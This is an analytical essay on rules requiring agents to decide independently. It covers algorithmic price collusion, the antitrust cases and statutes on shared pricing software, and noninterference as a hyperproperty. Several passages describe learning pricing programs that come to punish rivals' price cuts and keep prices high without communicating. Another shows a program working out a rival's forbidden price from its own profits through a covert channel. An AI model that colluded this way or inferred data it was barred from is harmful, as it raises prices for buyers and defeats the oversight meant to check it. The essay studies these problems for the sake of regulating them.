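# Rules that require agents to decide independently: how to specify, train and verify them

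## Forbidding dependence instead of an action

An independence requirement forbids an agent's choice from depending in a specified way on what other agents do or decide. The agent can be a person, a company or a program. Price-fixing law is a familiar example. In the United States, a shop can legally charge a high price that it chose on its own, but it may break the law by charging the same price under an agreement with a competitor. Companies now leave some of their pricing, bidding and trading to programs, including programs that learn their own rules, so this old legal idea now raises technical questions about how to state the requirement exactly, how to train a program to meet it, and what evidence would show a breach.

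### Ten weeks of high prices

Take two sellers, A and B, who offer the same book. Every Monday each of them picks a low price of 8 or a high price of 12, before seeing what the other has picked for that week. Their weekly profits follow the numbers that the economist Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives for a market of this kind:

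| | B charges 8 | B charges 12 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 8** | A earns 2, B earns 2 | A earns 6, B earns 1 |
| **A charges 12** | A earns 1, B earns 6 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

A and B would both rather charge 12 each than 8 each. But each earns more in any given week by charging 8, whatever the other charges. If an observer finds that both charged 12 for ten weeks in a row, at least four processes could have produced that pattern.

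Demand may have risen because a popular teacher put the book on a reading list. If both sellers noticed and each could sell its whole stock at 12, the table would not apply for those ten weeks, and 12 would be each seller's best price whatever the other charged.

Or the managers spoke on the phone the Sunday before and promised each other to charge 12.

Alternatively, there was no call, and each seller follows its own rule. It charges 12 as long as both sellers have always charged 12, and switches permanently to 8 after the first price cut. Neither cuts its price, because that would end the more profitable weeks at 12.

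Or both sellers bought the same pricing program. The two copies receive the same data and go through the same steps, so both return 12.

The same prices can result from collusion or from independent decisions. Harrington gives the example of one firm raising its price and the other soon matching it. This could happen because both firms' costs rose, or because the first firm's increase was an invitation to collude that the second accepted. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) similarly tells motorists that when gasoline stations raise their prices together, the cause could be price fixing or a change in the price of crude oil.

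More data, such as phone logs and sales figures, could establish that the managers talked and that demand rose, but not which of the two mattered. The managers might have charged 12 even if they had talked only about football, or they might have gone back to 8 without the promise, despite the rise in demand.

### Why one action is not enough

By contrast, an inspector can enforce the rule "never charge above 10" just by reading price tags. The inspector doesn't need to know anything about the other seller or about anyone's reasons.

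Under the rule "choose your price independently of the other seller", a seller may charge 12 because of demand but not because of the phone call. Even a price of 8 can break the rule, since the FTC also counts agreements to lower prices as price fixing. The breach lies in how A's choice depends on B's. To find it, an inspector has to know what A would have done if B had acted differently, but any one history shows only what B actually did. Computer scientists call requirements on whole sets of histories hyperproperties, and an inspector cannot always tell from a single history whether such a requirement has been met.

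Other fields have rules of this form. The US Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Certificate of Independent Price Determination* (1985) requires bidders for government contracts to certify that they arrived at their prices "independently". British exam boards define collusion as "working collaboratively with others, beyond what is permitted" in the JCQ's *Suspected malpractice policies and procedures*. In US campaign finance, the FEC's *Making independent expenditures* exempts spending for or against a candidate from contribution limits if the spender did not consult or cooperate with any candidate or party. The Supreme Court struck down separate limits on what parties spend in coordination with their own candidates in June 2026, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026).

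### Policies, games and learning

A *policy* is an agent's full rule for what to do given what it has observed, including in situations that never arise. A *run* is one complete record of what the agents observed and did. Many policies can fit the same run. Suppose each seller in the example remembers only last week's pair of prices. There are four possible pairs, and a policy assigns a price of 8 or 12 to each, so each seller has 16 possible policies (ignoring its price in week one). If both sellers charge 12 for ten weeks, the run shows only what each does after a week in which both charged 12. It doesn't show what they would do after the other three pairs, so eight policies per seller fit the run, or 64 combinations for the two sellers.

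One of the eight policies is to always charge 12. Another, which Harrington describes, is to charge 12 if last week's two prices matched and 8 if they differed. A seller with this second policy responds to a price cut by charging 8 for one week and then returning to 12, while a seller who always charges 12 doesn't respond. Both policies produce the same run here because neither seller cut its price.

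Sellers have a reason to punish each other because A and B meet every Monday. If they met for only one week, the only stable outcome would be for both to charge 8. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. The competitive price in this market is therefore 8, and 12 is *supracompetitive*, meaning above the competitive equilibrium price of the one-week game. Further equilibria appear in a *repeated game*, where the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can remember what happened.

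Suppose a seller values next week's profit at a fraction δ of this week's, the week after at δ², and so on. If its rival follows the unforgiving rule (charge 8 forever after any cut), a seller that cuts its price earns 6 instead of 4 that week, a gain of 2. It then earns 2 instead of 4 in every later week, a loss with a present value of 2δ/(1−δ). The cut is therefore unprofitable if δ is at least one half. Two sellers who are patient enough can both follow the rule in equilibrium, and so charge 12 indefinitely without communicating.

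The forgiving policy is worse at deterring price cuts. A cut still gains 2 and now costs only 2δ, so it is profitable for any seller who discounts the future at all. A seller who gives future profits full weight just breaks even. Harrington writes that the one-week punishment holds if the seller gives enough weight to future profits, but on his own numbers that means full weight. Two weeks of punishment would work if δ is at least about 0.62.

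Policies of this kind keep prices high while rivals do and respond to a price cut by charging low prices for a time. They are called *reward-and-punishment strategies*. Harrington defines collusion as using these strategies to keep prices above the competitive level, so under his definition collusion is a property of the policies, and high prices are its result. Collusion is usually called *explicit* when the parties communicate and *tacit* when they do not, so the phone call is explicit collusion and the punishment policies without a call are tacit collusion. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, doubt that this distinction will hold for AI agents, which can communicate in ways very unlike human conversation.

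A program can learn a punishment policy without anyone writing it. In *reinforcement learning*, a program searches for a policy by trial and error. It tries prices, observes the profits, and shifts toward the choices that earned more, while occasionally trying others in case they are better. If B's policy were fixed, some algorithms would be certain to find A's best reply eventually. When B is also learning, A's best reply keeps changing, and Harrington notes that the two programs may never settle, or may settle on any of several pairs of policies. They might end up charging 8, or they might learn to punish price cuts, in which case the managers who bought the programs could truthfully say they never intended it.

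### Forcing a price

An *intervention* forces one variable to a set value and lets everything else run as before. Suppose somebody overrides A's price in week 11 with 8, then watches B in week 12.

| Process behind the high prices | B's price after the forced cut | What would move both prices together |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in demand | Stays at 12 | Demand falling back |
| Phone call | Depends on what the managers agreed about cheating | A different call, or none |
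| Punishment policies | Drops to 8 | A cut by either seller |
| Copies of a program that ignores rivals' prices | Stays at 12 | An edit to the shared program |

The forced cut reveals punishment that was not visible during the ten quiet weeks, but it doesn't distinguish the effect of demand from that of shared code. Telling them apart would require intervening on one or the other. Both are examples of a *common cause*, something that affects two agents and makes their choices correlate even though neither agent influences the other.

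A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened in a particular past run, given everything that did happen. An example is a claim about what B would have charged in week 6 if A had charged 8 in week 5. Counterfactuals differ from interventions when chance is involved. If B's program tosses a coin to decide whether to punish, repeated interventions will show that it punishes half the time, but the counterfactual about week 6 depends on how the coin landed that week. Accusations are usually about particular weeks, so they usually depend on counterfactuals, while a laboratory test measures the effects of interventions.

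Emilio Calvano and colleagues ran the forced-cut test on learning algorithms in 2020 and found that the algorithms retaliated. The test is easy to run in a simulated market because the experimenter controls both sellers, but a null result would be hard to interpret. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) analyses pricing algorithms that can lock in supracompetitive prices without communication or shared data, and warns that tests that look for punishment can miss this form of high pricing.

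### Four kinds of dependence

"Independent" can exclude quite different things, and a rule has to pick.

*Reacting to observed behaviour* is the most ordinary form of dependence. For example, B sees that A charged 8 last week and responds. The FTC tells companies that they may watch competitors' advertisements and match their discounts, and says such matching is frequent in highly competitive markets. But a policy of punishing price cuts also relies on reacting to observed prices. If B drops its price to 8 after A's cut, it could be competing for customers or punishing A to keep prices high. The two differ in what B does next and in what A expected beforehand.

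*Communicating* means passing a message about what one will do, or doing anything that serves as such a message. Regulators find this the easiest kind of dependence to write into a rule. The bidders' certificate covers any consultation, communication or agreement with a competitor, for the purpose of restricting competition, about prices, the intention to bid or the methods of calculating a bid. Campaign-finance rules are broader in that the FEC can find coordination without any agreement, but they generally exclude material from a public source, such as a candidate's speech or website.

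*Correlating through a common cause* requires no contact between the agents. Wheat farmers, for example, charge the same price and all raise it after a drought. Hammond and colleagues point out that two agents' decisions can become correlated only if information is transferred between the systems that determine them, and that either a common cause or a conversation can provide this transfer. No sensible rule forbids two sellers from noticing a rise in demand. A shared pricing program is less clear-cut because, although it is also a common cause, somebody chose it and could have chosen differently.

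*Reasoning about the other's decision procedure* is the strangest of the four. Suppose A's program has the information that B runs an identical copy. It could compute that the copy will return whatever it returns, and that A earns 4 if both return 12 but only 2 if both return 8, so it returns 12. This works in a single week, without any history or messages. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called it superrationality, and Hammond and colleagues connect it with evidential decision theory, the view that an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. On the more usual view, A should return 8, because forcing A's output to change would not change the copy's output. For the same reason, the forced-cut test cannot detect this kind of reasoning. A better test would give A's program the information that B runs something else, and check whether it still returns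 12.

Banning any thought about rivals would go too far, though. In the book market, 8 is the better price for the week whatever the other seller does, but in most markets the best price depends on what rivals charge, so a seller has to predict their prices to compete.

### Harm is a separate matter

High prices alone do not amount to collusion, even though they are why people object to it. In Harrington's counterexample, a group of firms lobbies the government for a price floor. Buyers pay more, but the firms need no reward-and-punishment scheme to keep the price up. Similarly, two sellers who each charge 12 out of habit, without considering the other, harm buyers as much as two who agreed on that price.

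The separation is less trivial in theoretical models. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, Cho and Williams (2024) modelled a market of two short-sighted firms that choose their pricing algorithms independently, and closed every channel for explicit or implicit collusion that they could identify. Prices still repeatedly rose to collusive levels. The model removes the causal links that a rule against collusion would normally target, but each firm's sales still depend on the other's price, as in any market with two sellers.

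Dependence without harm is even more common. For example, when B sees A's discount and matches it, buyers gain. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) warns that a ban on all implicit exchange of information could rule out algorithms that find competitive prices. It proposes that regulators separate the information a seller needs to optimise from the information that predictably enables coordination. This distinction is desirable, but A's last price falls into both categories, because B needs it to optimise and it also predictably enables coordination.

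A recent dispute shows that whether a seller reacts to its rivals is a different question from whether it behaves competitively. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes an equilibrium with prices above the competitive level. One seller uses a learning algorithm that adapts until it could not have gained by consistently swapping one of its prices for another. The other draws its prices from a fixed distribution and makes no threats. The paper suggests that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need rethinking. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that this is not collusion, because one seller is behaving competitively and the other is not. Hartline's reading fits the ordinary meaning of "collusion" better. But a rule against reacting to rivals would catch the adaptive seller, which Hartline considers competitive, and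 clear the other, which doesn't react. A rule that covered the second seller would have to depend on why it chose its prices, including whether it did so because it knew what kind of algorithm it was facing.

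## Cartel law and the test of independent action

Courts have spent more than a century deciding which kinds of dependence a rule against collusion should cover. US courts settled mostly on a test of communication. Sellers may watch each other and react, but they may not reach an agreement. European law states the independence requirement more explicitly and draws the line in nearly the same place. Pricing programs are hard to judge under either approach, because two programs can come to punish each other's price cuts without anything a court would recognise as communication.

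### Agreement and concerted practice

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court confined the ban to unreasonable restraints, and courts now treat the three nouns as a single requirement of agreement. *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a Third Circuit ruling on hotel-pricing software, repeats the standard definitions of agreement, which include a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal *per se*, so a court doesn't ask whether it did harm. Most other agreements fall under the *rule of reason*, under which a court weighs their harm to competition against their benefits.

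Harrington explains that sellers in a cartel usually communicate first, which lets them adopt reward-and-punishment strategies that keep prices high. US law forbids only the communication. High prices are not enough for a court to find a violation, even if the sellers also punish each other's price cuts. Harrington notes that successful plaintiffs have almost always had evidence of an overt act of communication. In the book market, the managers' phone call is therefore illegal, but the same punishment policies would be lawful without it.

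Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements, decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices". In the *Dyestuffs* case of 1972, the EU's Court of Justice described a concerted practice as coordination that falls short of an agreement but knowingly replaces the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Three years later, in *Suiker Unie*, a case about sugar producers, the Court said that each firm must determine its market policy independently. A firm may still adapt intelligently to what its competitors do and to what it expects them to do. But it may not have direct or indirect contact with them that has the purpose or effect of influencing their conduct or revealing its own plans.

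*Suiker Unie* therefore permits sellers to depend on each other by reacting to observed behaviour, but not by communicating. The court did not have to consider sellers who run the same program or reason about each other's code.

Later rulings deal mainly with proof. In *Wood Pulp* (1993) the court held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them. In *Anic* (1999) it held that once the authorities have proved that competitors concerted with each other, a court presumes that a firm which stayed in the market used what it had learned, unless the firm proves otherwise. The firm, rather than the authorities, therefore has to deal with the hard question of what it would have charged without the contact. *Eturas* (2016) applied similar reasoning to software. The operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking platform sent agencies a system message announcing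 a cap on discounts. The court held that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it, but that a court could presume an agency had joined in if it knew of the message and did not object or otherwise distance itself.

### Turner, Posner and the missing remedy

Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued in 1962 that tacit collusion should not count as agreement. In a market with few sellers, each knows that rivals will respond to a price cut, and a sensible seller takes that response into account just as it does its costs. Turner worried mainly about the remedy, because an injunction would have to either tell sellers to behave irrationally, by ignoring something they knew, or regulate their prices. He preferred to break up the firms where concentrated markets kept prices high.

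Richard Posner, then also a law professor, replied in 1969 that having few sellers does not make high prices inevitable. A seller that raises its price and waits for the others is making an offer, and the others accept it by following. They could refuse, and the threat of penalties would give them a reason to. Posner kept the analogy as a federal judge, and Harrington quotes a 2002 opinion that compares such a price rise to "the offer of a unilateral contract". But Turner's position had become the law, and Posner later wrote, as a judge, that a firm does not break the law by raising its price "counting on its competitors to do likewise", so long as they have not communicated about it.

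Stephen Breyer gave the best-known statement of the difficulty in *Clamp-All* (1988), which he decided as an appeals judge before joining the Supreme Court. He accepted that interdependent pricing is undesirable, but thought courts had no workable remedy, since no judge could sensibly order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors".

In the book market such an order would work. A seller that disregards reactions behaves as if δ, the weight it gives to next week's profit, were zero. Its best price each week is then 8, and a court could check that it charged 8. But this is possible only because the profit table is known. In a real market, costs and demand keep shifting, and the court would have to work out from them what a seller that disregarded reactions would have charged. That comes close to setting the price itself. Posner answers that penalties can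 deter collusion without anyone dictating a price, but this helps only if a court can tell afterwards who colluded, which takes much the same calculation. For human sellers, Turner and Breyer seem to have the stronger argument.

### Plus factors

Conspirators rarely record their agreements, so US courts accept circumstantial evidence. Parallel conduct alone is not enough, because sellers may do the same thing for separate reasons. A plaintiff must also show *plus factors*, facts that make an agreement more likely. The Third Circuit recognises at least three types: a motive to conspire, conduct against the seller's own interest, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances.

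The court defines conduct "against interest" as conduct that "would be irrational assuming that the defendant operated in a competitive market". This evidence is counterfactual, because it depends on whether the seller's conduct would still make sense if its rivals were free to undercut it and had no understanding with it. For seller A in the book market, 12 is the worse price in any single week, so charging it makes sense only if A expects B's later prices to depend on what A charges now.

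That is good evidence that the sellers' decisions depend on each other, but poor evidence that they agreed. Two sellers who settled on the unforgiving policy without communicating would look just as irrational by this test as two who settled on it by phone. The Third Circuit concedes that in a market with few sellers, evidence of motive and conduct against interest may only restate that the sellers are interdependent. To tell the two cases apart, a court must instead ask what the sellers would have charged if they had not communicated. Records of meetings and sudden breaks with past practice bear on that question more directly.

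The evidence plaintiffs need depends on the stage of the case. To win, they need evidence that "tends to exclude the possibility" that the firms acted independently, a Supreme Court phrase that Harrington quotes. To get past a motion to dismiss, which comes before they can demand the defendants' documents, they need only allege facts that make an agreement plausible. Much of the current law on pricing software comes from that early stage, before anyone has examined the software.

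### Harrington's proposal

Suppose each bookseller's manager buys a learning program without knowing that the other has done so, and the programs learn punishment policies. Harrington argues that nobody has violated section 1. The programs used only ordinary market data, so there was no overt act of communication. The managers did not foresee the outcome, so they had no mutual understanding.

A company is responsible for what its employees do, and perhaps it should be responsible for its software in the same way. That would require the programs themselves to have a meeting of minds, which Harrington doubts is possible. Harrington cites the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces correct answers without understanding Chinese. Even a program that understood its own pricing would also need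 to understand what the other program understood. Harrington acknowledges that philosophers dispute Searle's argument, so the prediction that courts would not accept an agreement between programs is a safer basis for the legal conclusion.

Some antitrust lawyers had already objected that programmers write the software and could make it obey the Sherman Act. Harrington replies that the Act, as courts read it, requires only that programs avoid the kinds of communication forbidden to human managers. A program that coordinates through its prices and sends no extraneous messages already complies.

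Harrington argues that courts came to police communication because they could not observe a manager's strategy, whereas a program's strategy can, in principle, be inspected. Harrington therefore proposes a per se ban on pricing algorithms with certain properties that support supracompetitive prices, whether or not anybody agreed to anything. In the two-price market, the banned property would be making one's price depend on the rival's past price. A seller could still charge 12 every week, but it could not reward or punish its rival. Harrington does not recommend that particular ban for real markets, where rivals' past prices help a seller estimate demand.

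The choice of property involves a trade-off, which Harrington measures with a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(banned | collusive) ÷ Pr(banned | competitive)

The ratio is the chance that the rule catches a collusive algorithm divided by the chance that it catches a competitive one. Take 1,000 algorithms, of which 100 are collusive. A broad rule that catches 90% of the collusive algorithms and 30% of the competitive ones has a ratio of 3, and it catches 90 collusive algorithms and 270 competitive ones. A narrow rule that catches 45% and 5% has a ratio of 9, and it catches 45 of each. The narrow rule is more accurate, but it misses 55 collusive algorithms, while the broad rule misses 10. Harrington therefore wants a reasonably high ratio, not the highest possible one.

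Whether any property scores well is an empirical question. Harrington is hopeful because the legitimate benefits of pricing software (estimating demand, finding the best price for current conditions, adjusting quickly, tailoring prices to customers) do not require influencing what rivals charge later. A seller can pursue these benefits without aiming to influence rivals, but its behaviour may still look as if it has that aim. If it predicts a rival's next price from the rival's last one, its own price will also respond to the rival's past prices, and an inspector would have to determine whether that response reflects a forecast or a threat.

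Harrington suggests gathering evidence by reading the code or testing it. Reading can work for simple learning methods that store a value for each price in each situation, since the policy is to choose the highest-valued price. It mostly fails with deep neural networks. Testing would involve feeding the program invented histories that differ only in rivals' prices, under a range of cost and demand conditions, and recording the prices it sets. If the program keeps learning, the policy tested may not be the one that set last year's prices.

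To find which properties to ban, researchers would let algorithms learn in simulated markets, look for features that are present when prices end up high and absent when they end up competitive, and then rerun the markets with those features banned. Researchers have since run many more simulations, which a later section covers. Harrington proposes using section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not require an agreement. In cartel matters, the FTC has mostly used it against invitations to collude that nobody was shown to have accepted.

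### Treating the algorithm as the agreement

In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (*Georgetown Law Technology Review*, 2026), Sethi argues that no new prohibition is necessary. On this account, courts tolerate tacit collusion only because a rule against it would cause too many mistakes. Parallel prices are ambiguous evidence, which makes collusion hard to prove, and Breyer's objection concerns the remedy. Algorithms ease both problems, because experts can examine or test them and a court can order a firm to stop using one without dictating its prices. Choosing an algorithm that facilitates collusion is then an avoidable act, and Sethi would classify the result as "tacit agreement", which section 1 already prohibits.

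Sethi applies this to three scenarios taken from the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, and offers a test for each:

| How the high prices arise | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| Programmers write collusive rules into separate programs | Experts read the code for rules that reward and punish rivals |
| Separate programs learn to collude | Experts run the program in a simulated market and see whether it settles on reward and punishment |
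| Rivals hand pricing to one supplier's program | Economists check whether subscribers' average price rises as more firms subscribe |

The claim about remedy is persuasive. A judge can order a firm to stop using a program and the firm can obey, and Breyer was not considering sellers that price by program. The claim about proof is less secure. Sethi writes that targeting these practices generates no error costs, but Harrington's scheme assumes that some innocent algorithms will fail any test. An innocent program could fail the subscriber test, for example, because in most markets a seller's best price rises when its rivals' prices rise. If the program merely corrected each new subscriber's habit of charging too little, earlier subscribers would have reason to charge more too, and the average price would climb without coordination. Tests for reward and punishment have the opposite weakness,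 since they can miss algorithms that sustain high prices, such as those described in *Learning to Charge More*.

Sethi also defines independence more strictly than *Suiker Unie* does. A firm acts independently if it "would have done the same no matter what" its rivals did. By that definition, a shop that matches a rival's discount isn't acting independently, although Sethi would not punish it. Most ordinary competition falls outside the definition, so the legal test has to rely on the narrower idea of an inefficient and avoidable mechanism.

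Sethi describes a 2024 ruling in the FTC's case against Amazon over Project Nessie, a pricing algorithm that, according to the FTC, identified products where other shops would follow Amazon's price increases. The judge let the claim go forward under the FTC Act, but only as a claim about a single firm's conduct, and only when that conduct was coupled with anticompetitive intent.

### The same software in Las Vegas and Atlantic City

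When competitors use the same supplier's program, lawyers call the arrangement *hub-and-spoke*, with the supplier as the hub and its customers as the spokes. A price-fixing conspiracy also needs a rim, an agreement among the customers themselves. Two federal appeals courts have ruled on claims about Cendyn, whose software recommends hotel room rates, but only the second had to decide whether the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged a rim. In both cases, the plaintiffs cited a 90% acceptance rate for the software's recommendations.

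In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit ruled against guests of Las Vegas Strip hotels in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*. The plaintiffs had dropped their appeal on the claim that the hotels agreed among themselves, so the judges had to assume there was no such agreement. The court rejected their remaining argument, that Cendyn's separate licences with each hotel added up to a restraint of trade, because each hotel remained free to set its own rates and had as much reason to undercut the others as before. The judges compared Cendyn to a market-research firm that tells several hotels that guests like to sleep late after a night at the casino. All of the hotels might start charging for late check-out, but they would still be competing. The court therefore treated the shared program as a common cause of the hotels' pricing decisions.

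The ruling is narrower than it first appears. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data in another's recommendations, and the court noted that its analysis might change if they had. It added that hotels could still be liable for agreeing to follow non-binding recommendations. It did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by giving a supplier the power to set its prices. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objects that the decision would exempt a common practice from scrutiny altogether. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

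Three months later, guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels won their appeal. Their complaint alleged that each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its private rates and occupancy, that the program used every hotel's data to produce each recommendation, and that all the hotels knew this. Staff needed special permission to override a recommendation, and Cendyn scored the hotels on how often they did. A Cendyn executive had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". According to the complaint, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% from 2017 to 2019, while their room revenue rose by about 22%.

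The Third Circuit gave most weight to the fact that an empty hotel room also loses a casino gamblers. When occupancy fell, at least one hotel should therefore have cut its rates. Keeping rates up made sense only if each hotel was confident that the others would not undercut it, and the judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation".

That goes too far, because the same opinion acknowledges that a few watchful sellers may keep prices high without any agreement. One of its footnotes also points to a different explanation. Gambling's share of the industry's revenue fell from about 72% in 2017 to about 55% in 2019, so hotels may have had less reason to fill rooms for the casino's sake. None of this shows that the court was wrong to let the case proceed, since plaintiffs at this stage need only a plausible story. The judges took the allegations as true and drew no conclusions about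 how the software works.

The hotels had signed up for the program over fourteen years, and the trial judge thought this ruled out parallel conduct. The appeals court looked instead at the hotels' continued use of the program, and observed that software that adapts to new data could begin to coordinate long after the first customer bought it.

The defendants' supporters asked whether petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet formula would now be conspirators. The court answered that spreadsheet users calculate separately, whereas this program allegedly gathered data from all the hotels and returned prices based on it. The court borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the FTC: if a man named Bob isn't allowed to collect every seller's confidential pricing plans and tell each of them what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either.

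The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reads the rulings as an emerging consensus in which claims survive if rivals pooled confidential data and fail otherwise. Pooling is reasonable to look for because it lets one hotel's confidential data influence another hotel's price, but it doesn't establish how that influence affects competition. The Third Circuit cites research by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better demand forecasts can make sellers more tempted to undercut each other. A program can also punish a rival's price cut without pooled data, by reading only public prices.

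### Restricting data and tools

Legislators and regulators have gone further, writing rules about what pricing software may take in or do. The largest case concerns RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords and by its own estimate holds at least 80% of that market. The Department of Justice's complaint in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al.* (2025) alleges that landlords supplied private lease data, updated nightly, knowing that the software would use it to recommend rents to their competitors. It quotes a RealPage executive predicting that if enough landlords used the product, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other".

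The settlement that the Department of Justice proposed in November 2025 bars RealPage from using competitively sensitive information to set rents, according to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). The trade publication Multifamily Dive lists the detailed terms. RealPage may train its models on nonpublic data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price decreases or aligned the prices of competing users. It must also stop surveying landlords for sensitive information and accept a court-appointed monitor.

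Most of these terms limit information, but the one about features limits the policy directly, much as Harrington proposed, and may be more important. A model trained on year-old data cannot learn from it that a neighbour cut its rent last week, but it could learn how to respond to cuts and apply that to current public listings. In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asks how limits on data would stop the company from recommending above-market rents. By May 2026 the department had answered the public comments and intended to ask the court to enter the judgment, according to Learn Laws' *DOJ Stands Firm on RealPage Antitrust Settlement Amidst Public Scrutiny* (2026).

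An early draft of California's law would have banned pricing algorithms that use nonpublic competitor data, but the ban was dropped, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses of Algorithmic* (2025). The law that passed, the California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025), defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data, public or private, to influence a price. Using one is unlawful as part of a conspiracy, which adds little to existing law, or if the user or distributor coerces somebody into adopting the recommended price. The act does not define coercion, so it is unclear whether override permissions and scores like Cendyn's would count.

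AB 325 may have a larger effect through its rule on complaints, which applies to every case under California's main antitrust statute, not only those involving software. A plaintiff must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but need not allege facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". California case law had previously required such facts, according to WilmerHale's *California Zeroes in on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025). A buyer suing the two booksellers would have had to allege something that counted against rising demand and separate policies as explanations. Now the buyer can start the case with facts that make the phone call plausible, but must still prove the conspiracy to win.

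New York went furthest, though only for housing. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) applies to software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processing them by computer, and recommending rents or other lease terms. The law deems it an unlawful agreement for a landlord to set rents based on these recommendations, knowingly or with reckless disregard. Nobody has to show that the landlord communicated with a rival, or that the rent would have been different without the software. The text does not distinguish between public and private data, so on its face it could cover a tool that averages advertised rents.

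The law took effect on December 15, 2025 (HSF Kramer, *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect*, 2025), and RealPage challenged it. A federal judge in Manhattan granted a preliminary injunction that blocks the state's attorney general from enforcing part of the law. The judge found RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed in arguing that the statute regulates protected speech (Law360, *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*). The state has asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

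These rules give different answers when two competitors separately buy the same program:

| Rule | The program uses only public prices | The program pools confidential data |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas ruling, Ninth Circuit | Lawful without an agreement between the buyers | Left open |
| Atlantic City ruling, Third Circuit | Not decided | Can support an inference of agreement, together with other facts |
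| RealPage settlement (binds RealPage only) | Limits on nonpublic data do not apply; limits on features that align prices do | Barred for setting rents; older data allowed for training |
| California, AB 325 | Unlawful only with conspiracy or coercion | Unlawful only with conspiracy or coercion |
| New York, for landlords (partly blocked) | Apparently unlawful if knowing or reckless | Unlawful if knowing or reckless |

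Rules about inputs are easier to enforce than rules about dependence, since an inspector can check a list of data sources. But a program may be able to infer the forbidden data from what it is allowed to see. In the book market, each of the four possible pairs of prices gives A a different weekly profit, so a program that sees only its own past profit can work out exactly what B charged. If it charges 12 after earning 4 or 2 (when the two prices matched) and 8 after earning 1 or 6 (when they differed), it follows the forgiving punishment policy from the previous section without receiving B's price. Harrington mentions the same problem in lending and insurance, where a model that never receives an applicant's race can reconstruct it from address and income. Real sales figures are noisier than this table, so the inference would be less exact, but a seller can still learn something about its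 rivals from a drop in orders.

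## Noninterference, a rule that compares runs

A seller that works out its rival's price from its own profit is using what computer security researchers call a covert channel, a route that nobody intended to carry information. Military computers had the same problem in the 1970s. They held files at several levels of secrecy, and access rules stopped users with a low clearance from opening the secret ones. But a program that could read a secret file could also signal "yes" by filling a shared disk or "no" by leaving it empty, and any user could check whether the disk had room. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) proposed *noninterference*, a rule about effects instead of access. Under this rule, nothing that one party does may change what another party observes.

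Mardziel (2007) describes the test in a thesis on systems with several agents. The machine runs on a sequence of actions by all the users, then runs again with one party's actions deleted. If the other party's observations are the same in both runs for every possible sequence, the party whose actions were deleted does not interfere with the other.

In the book market, B takes the place of the user with the secret, and A's price takes the place of the observation. B has to charge something, so an inspector can't delete its actions. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) describes a variant that suits this case better, which replaces the secret inputs with a fixed dummy input. Suppose B cuts its price to 8 in week 11 and A, which punishes cuts, charges 8 in week 12. If B's price were replaced with a dummy price of 12 in every week, A would charge 12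 in week 12, so A's policy fails. The forced-cut test is one such comparison. Noninterference requires A's prices to match those in the dummy run for every sequence of prices that B could charge.

### Two runs to show a breach

The rule "never charge above 10" divides runs into allowed and forbidden ones, and a seller complies if all its runs are allowed. Noninterference is different because whether a run is acceptable depends on which other runs the same system can produce, as Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain in *Hyperproperties*. Ten weeks with both sellers at 12 are fine if A would have charged 12 anyway, but they are a symptom of a breach if A would have punished the other seller for cutting its price. The rule therefore has to allow or forbid whole sets of runs, each containing every run that one system can produce. Clarkson and Schneider named such a rule a hyperproperty. A limit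 on a website's average response time over all its runs is another example, since one slow run is tolerable if the others are fast enough.

They also worked out how much evidence is needed to prove a breach. A single price of 11 breaks the rule "never charge above 10", and nothing the seller does later can undo that. Proving a breach of a hyperproperty may take several partial runs together. If *k* runs are always enough, the rule is *k-safety*. A ban on responding to a rival is 2-safety for a seller that doesn't randomise. Two runs prove a breach if the seller had the same permitted information in both, its rival charged different prices, and the seller's own prices then differed.

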